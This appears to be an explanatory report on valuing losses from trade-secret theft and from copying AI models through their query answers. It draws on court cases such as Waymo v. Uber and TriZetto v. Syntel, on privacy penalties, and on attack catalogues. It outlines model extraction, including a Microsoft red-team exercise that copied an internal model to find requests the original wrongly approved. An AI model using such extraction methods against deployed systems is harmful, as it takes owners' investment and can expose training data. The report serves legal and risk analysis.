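The copier pays $2,500 for 5,000 answers, while an honest rival pays $100,000 for 5,000 expert labels, 40 times as much. But the total cost of bringing a product to market is $652,500 for the copier and $750,000 for the rival, so the copier saves only 13%.

The copy is also less accurate, at about 77% against 90% for the original. If 3,000 more expert labels closed that gap, they would cost $60,000 and cut the saving from $97,500 to $37,500. If it took 4,875 labels, the copier would have saved nothing. More labels might not close the gap, because standard networks trained on the real diagnoses did no better than the copy.

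To estimate lost licences, suppose the copy takes two hospitals from the owner for three years. That would cost the owner $120,000, but only if the copy won approval and the hospitals accepted its lower accuracy. To estimate the royalty, suppose the owner and the copier would have split the copier's saving equally. A sensible copier wouldn't pay more than this saving. Uber's damages expert similarly argued in a lawsuit over self-driving cars that the cost of independent development should cap a royalty (Bratic (2017), in *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic*).

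| Method | Treating the copy as equal to the original | Allowing for accuracy and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Build cost | $750,000 | $250,000, since the copier doesn't get the approval |
| Lost licences | $120,000 | Nothing until the copy is approved |
| Copier's saving | $97,500 | $37,500 |
| Reasonable royalty | $48,750 | $18,750 |

The example may understate the saving in one respect. RadFormer was more accurate than the radiologists, so its answers would probably be better labels than theirs. A rival that didn't copy the model would need biopsy results to get labels as good, and those cost far more than $20 each unless a hospital already has them.

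### One theft, five prices

TriZetto, which makes software for health insurers, won a verdict that its contractor Syntel had misappropriated 104 trade secrets. The courts then spent years on what the theft was worth:

| What the figure measures | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Syntel's profit from the secrets | $0.8 million | Appeal court treated it as part of TriZetto's own loss |
| TriZetto's lost profits, first trial | $8.5 million | Replaced by the retrial figure |
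| TriZetto's lost profits, retrial | Nearly $70 million | Trial judge upheld it in March 2026 |
| Reasonable royalty on the trade secrets | $142.4 million | Trial judge threw it out in 2024 |
| Development costs Syntel avoided | $284.9 million | Appeal court threw it out in 2023 |

The two smallest figures come from Ocean Tomo, a firm that values intellectual property, and the two largest from Justia's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd., et al. v. The TriZetto Grp* (2023). The largest is nearly 350 times the smallest.

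The appeal court rejected damages for avoided costs because TriZetto's software had gained value since the theft and a court order already barred Syntel from using the secrets, according to Gibson Dunn's *Second Circuit Rules on Trade Secret Specificity and Unjust Enrichment* (2023). The royalty was thrown out because New York law ties damages to the owner's actual loss, as Faegre Drinker's *Under New York Law, Trade Secret Damages Must Reflect Plaintiff’s Actual Loss* (2024) explains.

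At the retrial, TriZetto argued that competition from Syntel had forced it to cut its prices. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade-Secret Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge accepted price cuts for customers Syntel had never served as part of the loss, because there was evidence that the discounts had spread to them. An owner who counts only the customers who left may therefore miss most of its loss.

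### Waymo v. Uber

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, sued Uber in 2017 over secrets in its lidar sensors. Waymo alleged that the engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up, which Uber bought less than a year later, KQED reported.

Waymo's damages expert started from an Uber slide estimating that buying the start-up could speed up Uber's self-driving work by one to two years, adding between $836 million and $2.61 billion in future profit. He then credited single trade secrets with up to two years of that speed-up. His headline figure was $1.86 billion, according to Atkins (2017), in *Waymo Can't Use $1.86B Damages Report In Uber Trial*. That matches the slide's cautious two-year estimate of $1.69 billion, plus the 10% he added for a royalty.

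In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred an expert's testimony on the value of trade secrets. The expert had relied on a slide that valued Uber's whole acquisition, including a team of experienced engineers whom Uber was entitled to hire. His figures for eight secrets added up to more than $5.5 billion, over twice the slide's highest estimate for everything. He had said that the figures shouldn't be added, but he hadn't explained why in his report.

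The judge still allowed the jury to see Uber's own documents. One listed the value of each month of development saved as $20 million, so two years would be worth $480 million.

The companies settled in February 2018, days into the trial. Fortune's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit* (2018) reported that Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $244.8 million at Uber's $72 billion valuation. That is close to one year of saved development at Uber's own rate. Carrier Management (2018) reported that Waymo had earlier sought at least $1 billion and that Uber denied receiving or using any of Waymo's secrets. The settlement is the best public figure for the vehicle sector, but it reflects what each side thought it might lose at trial, and Uber, which hadn't yet gone public, paid in shares. The settlement also concerned hardware, not a trained model. Levandowski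 pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret and received a presidential pardon in 2021.

### Trading code and trading signals

The finance case most like copying a model through queries involves Yihao Pu, an engineer at the Chicago trading firm Citadel. He took thousands of files of "alphas", the predictions Citadel's models made about prices, and used them in his own account to try to replicate its trading. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Analyst Sentenced To Three Years In Prison For Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that the judge put the intended loss at about $12.2 million, a figure that also covered code Pu had taken from a previous employer. Pu lost $40,000 on his trades, according to Justia's *United States v. Pu* (2016).

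Citadel's share of the figure was $10.1 million, the cost of developing the code behind the alphas. Pu's lawyers objected in the *Pu defense sentence memo* that he had taken only the outputs, had no access to the code and couldn't have worked it out. An appeal court threw out the sentence in 2016. It called development cost an "easy figure to use" but found no evidence that Pu meant to cause a loss of that size, according to Hawkins (2016). The court also faulted the trial judge for ignoring the argument about outputs, according to Midpage's *United States v. Yihao Pu* (2016), so the case never settled how much less a model's outputs are worth than its code.

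The same rule applied in a pharmaceutical case with a much larger claimed loss. A GlaxoSmithKline scientist took about 200 documents for a company she had co-founded. According to the appeal ruling, FindLaw's *United States of America v. Yu Xue*, a government expert put the intended loss at over $1 billion, but the court found it to be $0 because prosecutors hadn't shown that the defendants set out to cost the company money. Losing exclusive control of a secret doesn't count as a loss under these guidelines unless it causes harm measurable in money. The government's figure would have led to a recommended life sentence, but the scientist received eight months.

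Other trading cases give different kinds of figures. Judge Raggi wrote that Samarth Agrawal printed Société Générale's trading code onto thousands of sheets of paper for a competitor that had promised him hundreds of thousands of dollars to replicate the system. That promise is the closest figure here to a market price, although it also covered his labour. Jane Street, a trading firm, blamed a 50% fall in profits on two former traders using its strategy at the hedge fund Millennium (BNN Bloomberg (2024)). Claims Journal (2024) reported that the strategy had made $1 billion in 2023 and that the two firms settled on undisclosed terms. The new competition could explain the fall in profits, but so could a change in the market.

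### What carries over to copying through queries

The copier's savings are the measure of loss that carries over best to AI models, because saving money is usually the reason for copying one. Whether a US owner can recover those savings depends on the court. A New York court would probably require a loss beyond the owner's lost profits, which may be hard to show because the owner of a copied model can go on selling it, as TriZetto could with its software. Courts in Texas are more generous. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a $168 million judgment against Tata Consultancy Services, made up of $56 million in avoided costs and $112 million in punitive damages.

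Judge Alsup's objection to the Waymo figures applies even more strongly to a thief model. The gallbladder copy got most of its ability from public photographs and unlabelled ultrasound frames, so the owner couldn't fairly claim the copy's whole value. Likewise, tuning a car-positioning filter for more than six months with ten engineers, at an assumed $25,000 a month each, would cost at least $1.5 million, but a copy that is off by a metre saves only part of that work.

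Lost fees are easier to calculate when the supplier charges for each query. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, lists avoiding those fees as one of the motives for copying a model. If a lender runs a million identity checks a year at an assumed 10 cents each, a working copy would cost the supplier $100,000 a year. The supplier would still have to prove that the lender used a copy, whereas investigators in the insider cases had files and download records to examine.

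### What a privacy loss costs

Regulators' penalties are public, but they are a poor guide to the harm to patients or customers. The GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and at half that for poor security. Anthem, a US health insurer, paid the federal health department $16 million after hackers took data on almost 79 million people, or about 20 cents a person. Equifax, a credit bureau, agreed to pay at least $575 million over a breach affecting 147 million people, or about $4 each. Both cases involved stolen databases, and no regulator appears to have fined a hospital, bank or carmaker because a trained model leaked its training records.

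A regulator can also order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app company that had trained face-recognition models on users' pictures without proper consent. Build cost is a reasonable measure of the loss in such cases, because the company no longer has the model.

Notifying people is cheaper. After a theft of the family-practice model, writing to all 26,948 patients would cost about $54,000 at an assumed $2 a letter. If one in ten accepted a year of identity monitoring at an assumed $60 each, that would add about $162,000. The investigation could cost more than both. Citadel claimed $759,649 for its inquiry into Pu and his colleague, but the appeal court set the award aside because the accounting was incomplete.

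Identity monitoring detects fraud, so it doesn't help a patient whose employer learns about an abortion or an HIV diagnosis. The patient might lose a job or stop telling doctors the truth, and neither would appear in the hospital's accounts. US courts often leave this harm out too. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses claim damages. By the same reasoning, a patient might have no claim in federal court if a thief could extract their notes but hasn't been shown to have done so. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself count as damage.

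### How many confirmed cases exist

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm that AI systems have caused. Neither these databases nor published enforcement records appear to contain a confirmed case of a criminal or competitor copying a deployed model through queries in healthcare, finance or vehicles. Researchers have copied models in all three sectors. OpenEvidence's lawsuits over its chatbot ended without a finding.

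Some entries that look relevant do not involve losses from model theft. In 2020, Microsoft's security testers queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources, built a copy of it from the results, and used the copy to find requests that the original wrongly approved (CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*). This was an exercise, but it shows that the method works against a model in use. The often-repeated figure of $77 million, which MITRE uses to illustrate the stakes, comes from a case in which criminals fooled a tax authority's face-recognition system.

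A count of zero is weak evidence that copying is rare. Data breach laws require companies to report the loss of personal data, so a bank that lost a model containing no personal data could keep the loss secret.

Surveys often describe sector losses without measuring them. RAND rates the consequences of model extraction as "High" and lists lost revenue and reputation among them, but gives no amounts. Zhao and colleagues describe finance as particularly vulnerable and cite a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates as a real-world example. Criminals can clone a voice from recordings without copying any bank's model, so the $35 million isn't evidence of what model extraction has cost the industry.
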